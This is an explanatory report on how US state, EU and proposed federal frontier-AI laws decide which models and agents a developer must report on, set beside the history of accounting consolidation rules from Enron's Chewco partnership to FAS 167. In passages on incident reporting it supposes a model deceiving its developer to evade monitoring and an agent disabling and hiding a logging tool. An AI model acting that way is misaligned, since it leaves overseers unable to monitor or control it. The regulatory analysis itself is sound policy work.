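# Which AI systems count as a lab's own for disclosure and oversight

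## What developers must report, and the cases the laws leave unclear

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the companies that train the most powerful AI models to report on the risks of those models, partly to the public and partly in confidence to an agency. The European Union has similar rules under its AI Act. All of these rules depend on which systems count as the company's own. The *reporting boundary* separates the systems that a developer must report on from those it need not. A chatbot that a company trains, names and sells is clearly inside the boundary, but the laws are less clear about models that only employees use and models that somebody else runs or has altered.

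Take an invented company, Larkfield, which sells access to a model called Wren 2 and took in $900 million last year. It also has four systems that are hard to place:

- Wren 3, a larger successor that Larkfield has not released. Several hundred of its staff use it every day to write code and plan experiments.
- A copy of Wren 3 that Larkfield Bio, a drug-research company with the same parent, runs on its own servers.
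- A version of Wren 2 that an insurer, one of Larkfield's customers, has fine-tuned on its own claims files.
- Some forty agents at work on Larkfield's code. An engineer started one of them, and that one started the rest.

A *model* is the very large set of numbers, called weights, that training produces and that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A *system* is the model plus everything used with it, including its instructions, tools and permissions. An *agent* is a system that works towards a goal over many steps, such as running programs or searching files, without a person choosing each step. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It may change the weights only slightly but the behaviour a lot. The insurer's version is a *derivative model*, which is a model made from another model, and the agents that no person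 started are *spawned agents*. All forty may run on a single copy of Wren 3, so counting models gives a very different total from counting agents at the same company.

### Which companies the laws cover

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York and Illinois adopted its definitions almost word for word. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations" (FLOP). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and has many possible uses. The total training compute includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model.

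A frontier developer is a person, in practice a company, who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A developer qualifies once it has begun a run and "intends to use" the necessary computation, though Illinois's definition leaves out the words about intention. Larkfield therefore became a frontier developer when it started its first large run, before it had anything to sell. Larkfield Bio only runs a model that another company trained, so on this wording it is not a frontier developer. Whether the insurer is one depends on whether the computation Larkfield used counts toward the insurer's fine-tuned model.

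The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents, but the main penalty clauses apply only to the large ones. A frontier developer with $400 million in combined revenue must therefore report an incident, but faces no fine under those clauses if it fails to. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff from the evaluation organisation METR, quotes the Californian clause, which allows up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

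A model that meets California's test also meets the test in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whatever its compute cost. Published accounts of New York's thresholds conflict, however. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, states that the act covers only models with more than $100 million in compute costs and counts a risk as catastrophic at 100 casualties. The cost floor was in the original bill, but the final version follows California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amending text, the New York State Senate's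 *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the whole earlier article with one that has no cost floor and sets the casualty figure at more than fifty. The new article is now in the state's official code (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

Kodama and Chen put the European threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP for a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of the American figure, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The Office can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. The Washington think tank CSIS contrasts this power with the fixed American thresholds in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of nine frameworks. The AI Act sets the duties, and a Code of Practice explains how a company can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to demonstrate compliance by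 other means.

### What becomes public, and when

The duty to publish reports depends on whether a developer "deploys" a model. All three state laws define "deploy" as giving a "third party" access to a frontier model so that it can use, alter or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count, and Illinois also excludes access primarily for researching it. A developer therefore does not deploy Wren 3 by letting an outside laboratory test it for dangerous abilities. None of the laws defines "third party".

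A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report must include a way for people to contact the company and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did under its safety framework. A model card or system card, the document that companies already publish with a new model, meets the requirement if it contains all this information.

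Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

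The other public document is the safety framework just mentioned. Only large developers need one, and they need it even before they release a model. The framework must cover the company's frontier models generally and describe, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and how it reviews risk before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", a phrase that no act defines. The company must also follow its framework. Anyone can therefore read how Larkfield would handle a model like Wren 3, but Larkfield does not have to disclose in any public document that Wren 3 exists.

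Larkfield Bio's copy may change this, depending on whether a sister company counts as a third party, which the laws do not define. If it does, Larkfield deployed Wren 3 on the day it handed over the weights, and a transparency report was due by then. If it does not, the transfer required no public disclosure. In the insurer's case, Larkfield clearly deployed Wren 2 and reported on it at the time, but it is unclear who, if anyone, must report on the version that came afterwards.

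In the EU, the corresponding event is placing a model on the market. Before doing so, a signatory of the Code gives the AI Office a report on the model's safety and security. Separate, disputed provisions determine how far the Act applies to a model that its developer keeps for its own use.

### What only officials see

Developers report separately on internal use, meaning their own use of models they developed. A large frontier developer in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement to any other schedule. All three states exempt these summaries from their public-records laws.

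The provision requires developers to summarise any existing assessments, but does not itself require them to make one. The pressure to make assessments comes from the framework, which must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. For Wren 3, the agency therefore learns roughly as much as Larkfield has committed in its framework to find out.

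Incident reports have a different trigger again. A frontier developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", released or not, and the reporting form has a field for whether internal use was involved. Four kinds of event qualify. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The second is theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and the third is loss of control of a model, but these two count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The fourth requires no injury and occurs when a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke that, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This could happen entirely inside Larkfield's offices. If one of the forty agents switched off a logging tool and hid it, the report would concern Wren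 3, because the statutes apply to models and have no separate category for agents.

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "its". If the insurer's version of Wren 2 causes a disaster, it is unclear whether the incident pertains to one of Larkfield's models, and Larkfield may know little about what happened. A sentence in Governor Hochul's signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), provided for a developer in that position to describe the limits of its knowledge. The amended statute does not contain that sentence.

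California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report within 24 hours to the appropriate police or safety authority. The European Code sets deadlines by type of harm, as Kodama and Chen explain: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of weights, even without an injury), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

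| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | above 10²⁶ FLOP | above 10²⁶ FLOP | above 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 2028 | Code: August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Public report | at or before deployment | at or before deployment | at or before deployment | main report goes to the AI Office |
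| Internal-use summary | every three months, or the company's own schedule | every three months, or an agreed schedule | every three months, or an agreed schedule | no separate quarterly summary |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Recipient of confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | new office in the Department of Financial Services | state emergency management agency; also the attorney general for incidents | European AI Office |

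The Illinois dates in the table come from the statute because summaries of it are incomplete. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2027 for the state disclosure requirement and the whistleblower rules, and January 2028 for the framework and the audits, but it gives no date for most of the reporting duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and postpones only the framework and the independent audits. On the plain text, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports are therefore required from January 2027. A large developer's transparency report must summarise assessments under a framework that Illinois does not require until a year later, but this will hardly matter for most companies because California already requires them to have a framework.

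New York and Illinois add one duty that applies regardless of deployment or risk. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement names the developer, its offices, its major owners and its contact persons. The developer must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and sooner if ownership of the model changes. Larkfield would fall under this rule as soon as anyone developed or ran Wren 3 in either state.

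### Where federal law stands

In September 2026 the main federal proposals on frontier AI were a House bill still in committee and a Senate draft. The executive branch has relied on voluntary arrangements. CSIS describes a June 2026 order that lets companies give the government access to models before release, and agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI for pre-release testing. A December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

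The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act. It grew out of a broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that the draft would bar state AI laws for three years. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the narrower bill on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It went to two House committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September.

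The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses California's definition of "deploy" and adds a reference to interstate or foreign commerce, so it would bring the same uncertainty about third parties into federal law. Unlike the state laws, it would count theft of weights and loss of control as incidents even if nobody was harmed. Its test for a large frontier developer also differs, requiring revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, counting affiliates, over the preceding 36 months. A "very large" developer, which would need continuous outside assessment, would have revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending. The bill would therefore cover a company that the state laws leave out because it spends heavily before it earns much.

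The bill also covers internal use more fully than its definition of "deploy" suggests. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risk from internal use, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of state laws that the bill would displace. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would go further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the federal government to block unsafe models, and also override state laws.

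An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, instead defines deployment as releasing a system, selling it or otherwise giving access to it outside the developer's custody. Staff use of Wren 3 would still not count. Providing the copy at Larkfield Bio probably would, because the weights are on another company's servers, and nobody would have to decide whether a sister company is a third party.

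### What a boundary is for

California's legislature made reports compulsory because not all companies reported in a "consistent and sufficient" way, according to the opening findings of SB 53, although companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The definition of which systems are covered should therefore include every dangerous system. The state laws meet that standard unevenly. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, but they require a public report on a particular model only when the developer deploys it.

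A boundary should also leave one identifiable party responsible for each system. New York requires three named contacts from every large developer, but these help only once it is clear whose system it is. The party with the legal duties can also be different from the one that knows what the system is doing. Larkfield has the duties for Wren 3 because it trained the model, while Larkfield Bio, which has no duties because it trained nothing, sees what the copy does each day.

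The third aim is to avoid having several parties repeatedly file the same facts. For this reason, the states accept existing system cards. They also let a developer meet the incident rules by following an equivalent federal regime once their agencies have designated one. Illinois will designate a regime only if it also requires independent audits.

These aims conflict. A boundary wide enough to catch every copy and variant of Wren 2 would make both Larkfield and its customers report on largely the same weights. A rule that only the original trainer reports is simpler, but it would require Larkfield to describe events inside an insurer's computers. A missing report looks like the worst of the possible failures, because an agency can merge two accounts of one incident but can't recover one that each party expected the other to file.

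By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The review does not cover "deploy" or "affiliate", the words on which the cases of Wren 3 and the copy at Larkfield Bio depend.

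## How accounting moved from ownership to control

Long before AI developers faced a similar problem, accountants had to decide whose accounts should show the debts of an entity that another company set up, funded or ran. From 1959, American rules used an *ownership test*, which assigns an entity to whoever holds most of its votes. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the rule-makers moved in two steps to a *control test*, which assigns an entity to whoever has the power to direct it, regardless of how much of it they own. The two tests can assign a system like the copy of Wren 3 at Larkfield Bio, which one company made and another runs, to different companies.

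### What consolidation is for

*Consolidation* is the accounting rule that a company must include another entity's assets and debts in its own accounts. The 1959 rule, Accounting Research Bulletin 51, says the purpose is to report on a parent and its subsidiaries "as if the group were a single company", mainly for the parent's shareholders and creditors. *Debate over consolidating statements* quotes the passage, which also includes a presumption that combined accounts are more meaningful than separate ones.

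Suppose a parent owes $200 million and its subsidiary owes a bank $300 million. Consolidated accounts show debts of $500 million and leave out whatever the two companies owe or pay each other, because a group cannot earn money from itself. If the parent does not consolidate, its balance sheet (the statement of what it owns and owes) shows $200 million of debt and a single line for its stake in the other company. That is a fair picture if the parent has little say in the other company and can lose only its stake, but it is badly misleading if the parent runs the other company and has itself promised to repay the bank.

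### The majority-vote test

Under Bulletin 51, a company generally consolidated any other company in which it held more than 50% of the voting shares. This is a *bright-line rule*, which depends on a fixed number or fact rather than on judgement, and anyone with a list of shareholders can apply it. The Journal of Accountancy noted in 1999 that the rule did not apply where control was temporary or did not rest with the majority owner.

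The vote test had to be amended even for ordinary companies. According to Deloitte's history of the consolidation rules, manufacturers used to leave wholly owned finance, insurance and property companies out of their consolidated accounts, on the ground that these were in a different line of business. A later standard ended that practice. Under further guidance, a majority owner does not consolidate a company if minority shareholders can block its ordinary business decisions. With those changes, the vote test still applies to companies with simple share structures.

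A test based on voting ownership works poorly for a *special-purpose entity*, a legal entity set up for one narrow task, often to hold assets or debt apart from the company that arranged it. The founding documents may fix almost everything the entity will ever do, so whoever holds the votes has little to decide. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, was working on the wider problem well before Enron failed. "We're trying to move away from the 'bright-line' mentality," Ronald Bossio, who led the project, told the Journal of Accountancy in 1999.

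### The 3% practice

Meanwhile accountants followed a looser set of conventions for special-purpose entities. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), usually known as the Powers Report, traces much of the guidance to leasing. In a typical deal, an entity borrowed money to buy a building or equipment and leased it to a single company, which could use the asset while keeping the debt off its books. Powers, Troubh and Winokur were Enron directors, and the board had asked them to investigate the company's dealings with partnerships that its own employees ran.

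The presumption was that the sponsor should consolidate the entity unless an independent owner controlled it and kept a substantive investment in it at risk for the whole life of the deal. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, put the minimum investment at 3% of the entity's total capital, but said the right level depended on the facts of each case. An investment did not count as at risk if somebody had guaranteed it or a return on it.

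These conditions did not stop the sponsor from guaranteeing the entity's debts. An entity could get 97% of its funding from debt, and the sponsor could be liable for all of that debt without reporting any of it on its balance sheet.

### Chewco

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, formed an investment partnership called JEDI. Enron contributed $250 million of its own shares and CalPERS contributed $250 million in cash. They controlled the partnership jointly, so Enron did not consolidate it. By 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to join a new partnership twice the size, and agreed to buy out CalPERS's share of JEDI for $383 million. Unless another independent partner took over that share, JEDI's debts would go onto Enron's balance sheet. Enron was already heavily in debt, and its energy-trading business depended on a good credit rating.

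Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, first proposed to manage the new partner personally. Lawyers advised that Enron would then have to disclose this to shareholders. Michael Kopper, who reported to Fastow and was too junior for that disclosure rule, took over the role. The lawyers drew up the papers for the new entity, Chewco, in about 48 hours. At first it had no equity at all, only bank loans with an Enron guarantee. Enron's staff understood that this did not meet the rules and planned to replace the funding before the end of the year. The replacement had three parts:

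- $240 million that Barclays lent to Chewco, with Enron as guarantor;
- $132 million that JEDI itself advanced to Chewco;
- $11.5 million of what the parties described as equity, or about 3% of the total.

No outside investor came forward to provide the equity. Kopper invested about $125,000, and Barclays supplied the other $11.4 million through two companies behind Chewco's limited partner interest. The papers resembled loan agreements, except that they used "certificates" for the notes and "yield" for the interest. Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity, which Powers and colleagues say was not unusual at the time.

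Barclays also required $6.6 million of cash in reserve accounts, which the two companies pledged as security for its $11.4 million. JEDI wired the cash on 30 December 1997. Barclays could not lose that part of its money, so at most $4.9 million of Chewco's equity was at risk, about 1.3% of its capital. Chewco therefore failed the 3% test. JEDI had stayed off Enron's books only because Chewco was supposedly independent, so Enron should have consolidated both from the start.

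The condition about control was much harder to settle. Kopper managed Chewco's general partner, but in December he had accepted modest limits on its powers and transferred the interest in its limited partner to a friend. Powers and colleagues thought these changes might have been enough to meet the condition. They also doubted that control by an employee of Kopper's rank could count as control by Enron. On control alone, Enron would have had an arguable defence, even though its employee ran Chewco and it had guaranteed most of the funding.

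Enron's staff found the papers on the reserve accounts in October 2001, after press reports led the board to ask about Chewco. On 8 November the company announced that it would restate its accounts back to 1997. Adding Chewco and JEDI had the following effect.

| | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit as first reported | $105m | $703m | $893m | $979m |
| Reduction in profit | $28m | $133m | $153m | $91m |
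| Reduction as a share of profit | 27% | 19% | 17% | 9% |
| Increase in reported debt | $711m | $561m | $685m | $628m |

Over the four years, Enron lost $405 million of reported profit, about 15% of the total. The Powers Report's opening summary gives bigger reductions for 1999 and 2000 because it includes another partnership, LJM1.

Although the purpose of the structure was to hide debt, consolidating it also lowered profit, probably in part because consolidation cancels income that a group earns from itself. In December 1997, Enron recorded a $10 million fee from Chewco for guaranteeing the Barclays loan. In March 1998, it recorded $25.7 million for managing JEDI, most of it for future years. Enron had also counted as income some of the increase in the price of its own shares held by JEDI, which accounting rules generally forbid.

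Enron filed for bankruptcy less than a month after the announcement. Chewco was not the only cause, as Enron had also reported a $544 million charge from another partnership in October. Powers and colleagues did not set out to explain the bankruptcy. They also could not establish why anyone had built Chewco in a way that plainly failed the test, because Kopper and Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, would not discuss it with them.

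Chewco broke the rule, but the rule was also weak. If an independent investor had put $11.5 million at risk and controlled Chewco, the accounting would have been correct, yet Enron would still have guaranteed $240 million of debt that did not appear on its balance sheet.

### From votes to expected losses

The FASB issued Interpretation No. 46 (FIN 46) in January 2003 and a revised version that December. The congressional hearings on Enron had sped up the work, according to Deloitte, and the board spent very little time on so large a change. IAS Plus' *FASB adopts new VIE (ex-SPE) consolidation rules* (2003) reported that more special-purpose entities would go onto their sponsors' books.

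The revised text, which the Department of Labor reprinted in a 2010 legal brief, sets out a two-stage test. A company first determines whether an entity is a *variable interest entity*, roughly one in which share votes are a poor guide to control. An entity qualifies if its equity is too small to finance its activities without further support. It also qualifies if its equity investors, as a group, lack the power to make the important decisions, do not have to absorb the losses, or have no right to the gains. Finally, an entity qualifies if it gives one investor few votes but carries on nearly all its business for that investor.

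The interpretation replaces the 3% minimum with a presumption that equity below 10% of assets is too small. A company can rebut this, for instance by showing that the entity's equity exceeds its expected losses. A risky entity may need more than 10%.

The second stage determines who consolidates the entity. A *variable interest* is a stake, such as a share, a guarantee or some kinds of loan, that gains or loses value with the entity's net assets. The company whose variable interests absorb most of the expected losses, or receive most of the expected gains, must consolidate. If one company has most of the losses and another has most of the gains, the company with the losses consolidates. Expected losses measure how far results may fall short of the average, weighted by probability, so even an entity that everyone expects to be profitable has them.

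Two of the details would have brought Chewco within the rules. Money that another party to the deal has lent to the investor does not count as equity, so the $11.4 million from Barclays would have been excluded. A company must also count its employees' interests as its own when it works out who consolidates, so Kopper's $125,000 would have counted as Enron's.

The board used losses as a stand-in for control because, as Deloitte explains, it doubted that an investor would accept most of the risk in an entity without having a say in it. Investors sometimes did, however, and companies with no power over an entity ended up consolidating it. projectfinance.law's *New Rules For Off-Balance-Sheet Financing* explains that if nobody had a majority of either the losses or the gains, nobody consolidated the entity. The board intended that result for entities that really did spread their risks.

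The test was also hard to use. GlobalCapital's *Consolidation Of Special Purpose Entities* called it "seemingly simple" but reported that accountants were still grappling with it. The rule covered many ordinary operating businesses as well as the structures it was meant for. The FASB's staff issued eight sets of interpretations before the end of 2003. Two of the seven board members, George Batavick and Leslie Seidman, voted against the revised version. They objected that companies with identical contracts could reach different conclusions because the board had given too little guidance on calculating expected losses.

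According to the accounting firm PwC, another weakness was that the 50% threshold had created a new bright line. Companies could arrange a deal to fall on whichever side they preferred. Mondaq (2009) described how some sponsors did this by having outsiders hold the instruments that bore the expected losses.

### From losses to power

In the financial crisis of 2008, some financial institutions took losses on entities that they had not consolidated. The FASB changed the test again in June 2009, with Statement 167, or FAS 167. It added the new rules to its official code that December, in FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009). The first stage, deciding whether an entity is a variable interest entity, remained in place with some changes. At the second stage a company now consolidates only if it has both of the following:

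- the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance;
- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

Bearing a majority of an entity's losses is no longer necessary or sufficient for a company to consolidate it. Several companies may have a significant stake in the same entity, but at most one can have power over it, so at most one consolidates it.

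Much of the update deals with how to recognise power. A company that could direct an entity has power over it even if it never does so. Another party's right to dismiss the manager makes no difference unless that party can use the right alone. A lender's right to block the sale of important assets usually protects the lender without giving it control. Companies must disregard terms that have no substantive effect. A sponsor does not gain power over an entity just by designing it, but its role in the design suggests that it had the opportunity and the incentive to arrange for power. A financial stake far larger than a company's stated power may also indicate that the company has more power than stated. If unrelated parties share power and each must consent to every important decision, none of them consolidates the entity.

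The International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules apply in many other countries, reached nearly the same position in IFRS 10. The board issued the standard in May 2011, and it took effect in January 2013, according to IAS Plus' *IFRS 10*. Under the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 10*, an investor controls an entity if it has power over the entity, is exposed to variable returns from it, and can use the power to affect those returns. The two boards had compared drafts while developing their standards. In IASB/FASB's *Agenda paper 8* (2009), the international board's staff recommended the American rule that when several parties each direct a different activity of an entity, the party that directs the most important one has the power.

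The main difference is in the first stage, where American companies still have to decide whether the voting rules or the special rules apply. Grant Thornton's *Under control* (2012) notes that IFRS 10 applies a single test to both ordinary companies and special-purpose entities. Grant Thornton expected little change in simple cases, where one company holds most of the votes.

### One entity under four tests

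In a hypothetical example, an entity owns $100 million of equipment. It paid with a $97 million bank loan and $3 million from an outside investor, who holds all the votes and keeps any profit. A sponsor arranged the deal and guarantees the loan, so it pays the bank the difference if the equipment sells for less than $97 million. The equipment has a 25% chance of selling for $80 million, a 50% chance of selling for $100 million, and a 25% chance of selling for $120 million. The example leaves out interest, fees and the timing of payments.

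Under the majority-vote test, the sponsor has no votes and does not consolidate. The investor does.

Under the 3% practice, the sponsor also does not have to consolidate the entity, provided the investor really controls it. The investor's $3 million is exactly 3% of the capital, and it is at risk because the guarantee protects only the bank. If the sponsor had secretly promised to repay half of the $3 million, only 1.5% would have been at risk and the sponsor would have had to consolidate, as in Enron's case.

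Under FIN 46, the equity is below 10% of assets, so the presumption is that it is too small. The average sale price is $100 million, and the only result below it is the $80 million sale:

- expected losses: 25% × $20 million = $5 million
- the investor's part: 25% × $3 million = $0.75 million
- the sponsor's part: 25% × $17 million = $4.25 million

The $3 million of equity does not cover the $5 million of expected losses, so the sponsor cannot rebut the presumption that way. The sponsor absorbs 85% of the losses, while the investor would receive all of the gains. Losses take priority over gains, so the sponsor consolidates. The contracts are the same as before, but the result is different because the guarantee now counts.

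The result depends heavily on the estimates. If an appraiser puts the low and high prices at $90 million and $110 million, expected losses fall to $2.5 million, which is less than the equity. The sponsor can then argue that the equity is sufficient, so the entity is not a variable interest entity and voting rights determine who consolidates it. On that argument the sponsor does not consolidate, even though in a bad year the sponsor would pay $7 million and the investor would lose only $3 million. Batavick and Seidman objected to something very close to this.

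The 2009 test also depends on who decides how to use, maintain and sell the equipment, which the example has not yet specified. The guarantee could cost the sponsor $17 million, which is clearly significant, so the remaining question is who has power over those decisions. If the investor makes them, the sponsor does not consolidate, though its large exposure is a reason to check whether the investor's power is real. If a management contract gives the decisions to the sponsor and the investor cannot end the contract, the sponsor consolidates. If both must agree to each decision, neither consolidates. IFRS 10 would probably give the same results, without the first stage.

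| Test | Does the sponsor consolidate? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | The investor holds every vote |
| 3% practice | No | The investor has 3% at risk and is in control |
| Expected losses (FIN 46) | Yes | The guarantee absorbs 85% of expected losses |
| Power (FAS 167), investor decides | No | The sponsor has exposure but no power |
| Power (FAS 167), sponsor decides | Yes | The sponsor has both |
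| Power (FAS 167), both must agree | No, and nobody else does | They share the power |

The management contract might also have been a problem under the 3% practice, which required the independent owner to have control. But accountants treated control as a subjective matter, and running an entity day to day did not determine who had it. The 2009 rules made control the central question and gave much more guidance on how to assess it.

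### What the control test costs

The guidance still required judgement. Under the update, whether a contract term is substantive depends on "all the facts and circumstances". At a roundtable that FASB (2008) held on the proposals, one participant thought them generally an improvement but complained that there was "no clear principle around the concept of 'control'". Accountants acting in good faith are much more likely to disagree about which activity matters most to an entity than about who holds 51% of the votes.

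A test based on power can also apply to companies that few people would regard as owners. An investment manager directs the funds it runs and takes fees from them, so the 2009 test could have put clients' money on the manager's balance sheet. The FASB let managers keep using the older rules for many funds. Deloitte notes that, for a time, a company had to work out which of four consolidation models applied to an entity before it could begin the analysis. In 2015, the board ended that arrangement and made fees less likely to trigger consolidation. It has since relaxed some rules for private companies as well.

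Much of the expense comes from gathering information. A company has to read the contracts, identify the decisions that matter and find out what rights others have, which can be difficult when somebody else keeps the records. FIN 46 excused a company from applying the rules to an entity created before the end of 2003 if it could not get the information after "an exhaustive effort". The company still had to disclose how many such entities there were and the most it could lose on them. The 2009 update kept the exception and described such cases as likely to be infrequent, especially where the company had helped to design the entity.

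Bright-line rules can also be expensive, because companies pay for advice on how to stay within them. According to Enron's records, Andersen charged it $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the LJM partnerships, on top of the normal audit fees.

The FASB justified the control test by arguing in the update that, for some entities, the simpler majority-vote requirement "may not identify the party with a controlling financial interest". To address the complaints about cost and judgement, the board stopped requiring companies to calculate expected losses to decide who consolidates, which had been one of the hardest parts of FIN 46. It also required companies to disclose the significant judgements behind their decisions.

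A company with a variable interest in an entity must also disclose the most it could lose, even if it decides that it has no power over the entity and does not consolidate it. Under that rule, Enron would have had to report its exposure to the $240 million loan whatever it concluded about Kopper. Disclosing the maximum loss limits the damage from a wrong judgement, if readers can understand the disclosure. Enron's reports mentioned the LJM partnerships, but Powers and colleagues found those passages "obtuse" and judged that they failed to convey what was going on.

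The FASB has not settled on a single consolidation model. In April 2022 it dropped a plan to reorganise the consolidation rules and began studying whether one model could serve all business entities. In January 2025 it asked companies, auditors and investors whether they wanted one.

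## Views that tie reporting to release or to the model

Accountants have found that power over an entity is hard to judge, and most AI laws and bills rely on facts that are easier to check. Under the *release view*, a developer's duties begin when it releases a system. Under the *model view*, they apply to every model above a set amount of training compute, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. The state laws combine the two, using training compute to determine which models count and deployment to determine when the public report is due.

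### The case for release

The release view comes from product law. In the EU, a manufacturer's duties apply when it places a product on the market. The European Commission's *What does it mean 'placing a product on the Union market'?* describes this as making the product available there for the first time, for payment or free of charge. Each individual item can be placed on the market only once, and the date determines which requirements it must meet. Cooley's *The new blue* (2022) cites long-standing guidance that a product a company makes for its own use is not placed on the market. Similarly, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* (2025), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

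A release is also hard to hide. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) criticises laws that wait for a release, but it gives a good account of their advantages. Once a model is on sale, a regulator can learn about it from users, outside researchers, journalists and competitors, and does not have to rely on the developer. Anyone can also compare the launch date with the date of the report, which outsiders cannot do for a training run or a tool for staff.

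Kwon and Casper trace release rules to the assumptions that development ends before deployment begins and that the risks come from outside users. Both assumptions were reasonable when a model did little before customers had it, since an outsider can't use an unreleased chatbot to plan a cyberattack. Evidence on powerful models that companies use before release has weakened both assumptions.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal tied their 2025 bill to release, at least in how they presented it. Senator Hawley's office wrote in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that developers would submit product information to the Department of Energy "before deploying their new technology". Nobody could deploy a model above 10²⁶ FLOP without taking part in the department's testing programme, and violators would be fined at least $1 million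 a day. Kwon and Casper conclude that the government could enforce the bill only against systems that a company releases.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) goes further and covers anyone who takes steps to start a large enough training run for use in commerce. These developers must join the programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request, and refusing carries the same daily fine as deploying unlawfully. The government could hold back a product at release, but the developer's duties would begin much earlier. The public transparency reports in the state laws are closer to a rule based only on release.

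Release rules also keep research free of paperwork. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, makes this argument for a related view, that the law should regulate how people use AI. Its *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* warns that rules on building models make it harder for small companies to compete with large platforms. A speaker on an a16z podcast adds that rules on development create loopholes because lawmakers must describe the system under development, and any description soon goes out of date.

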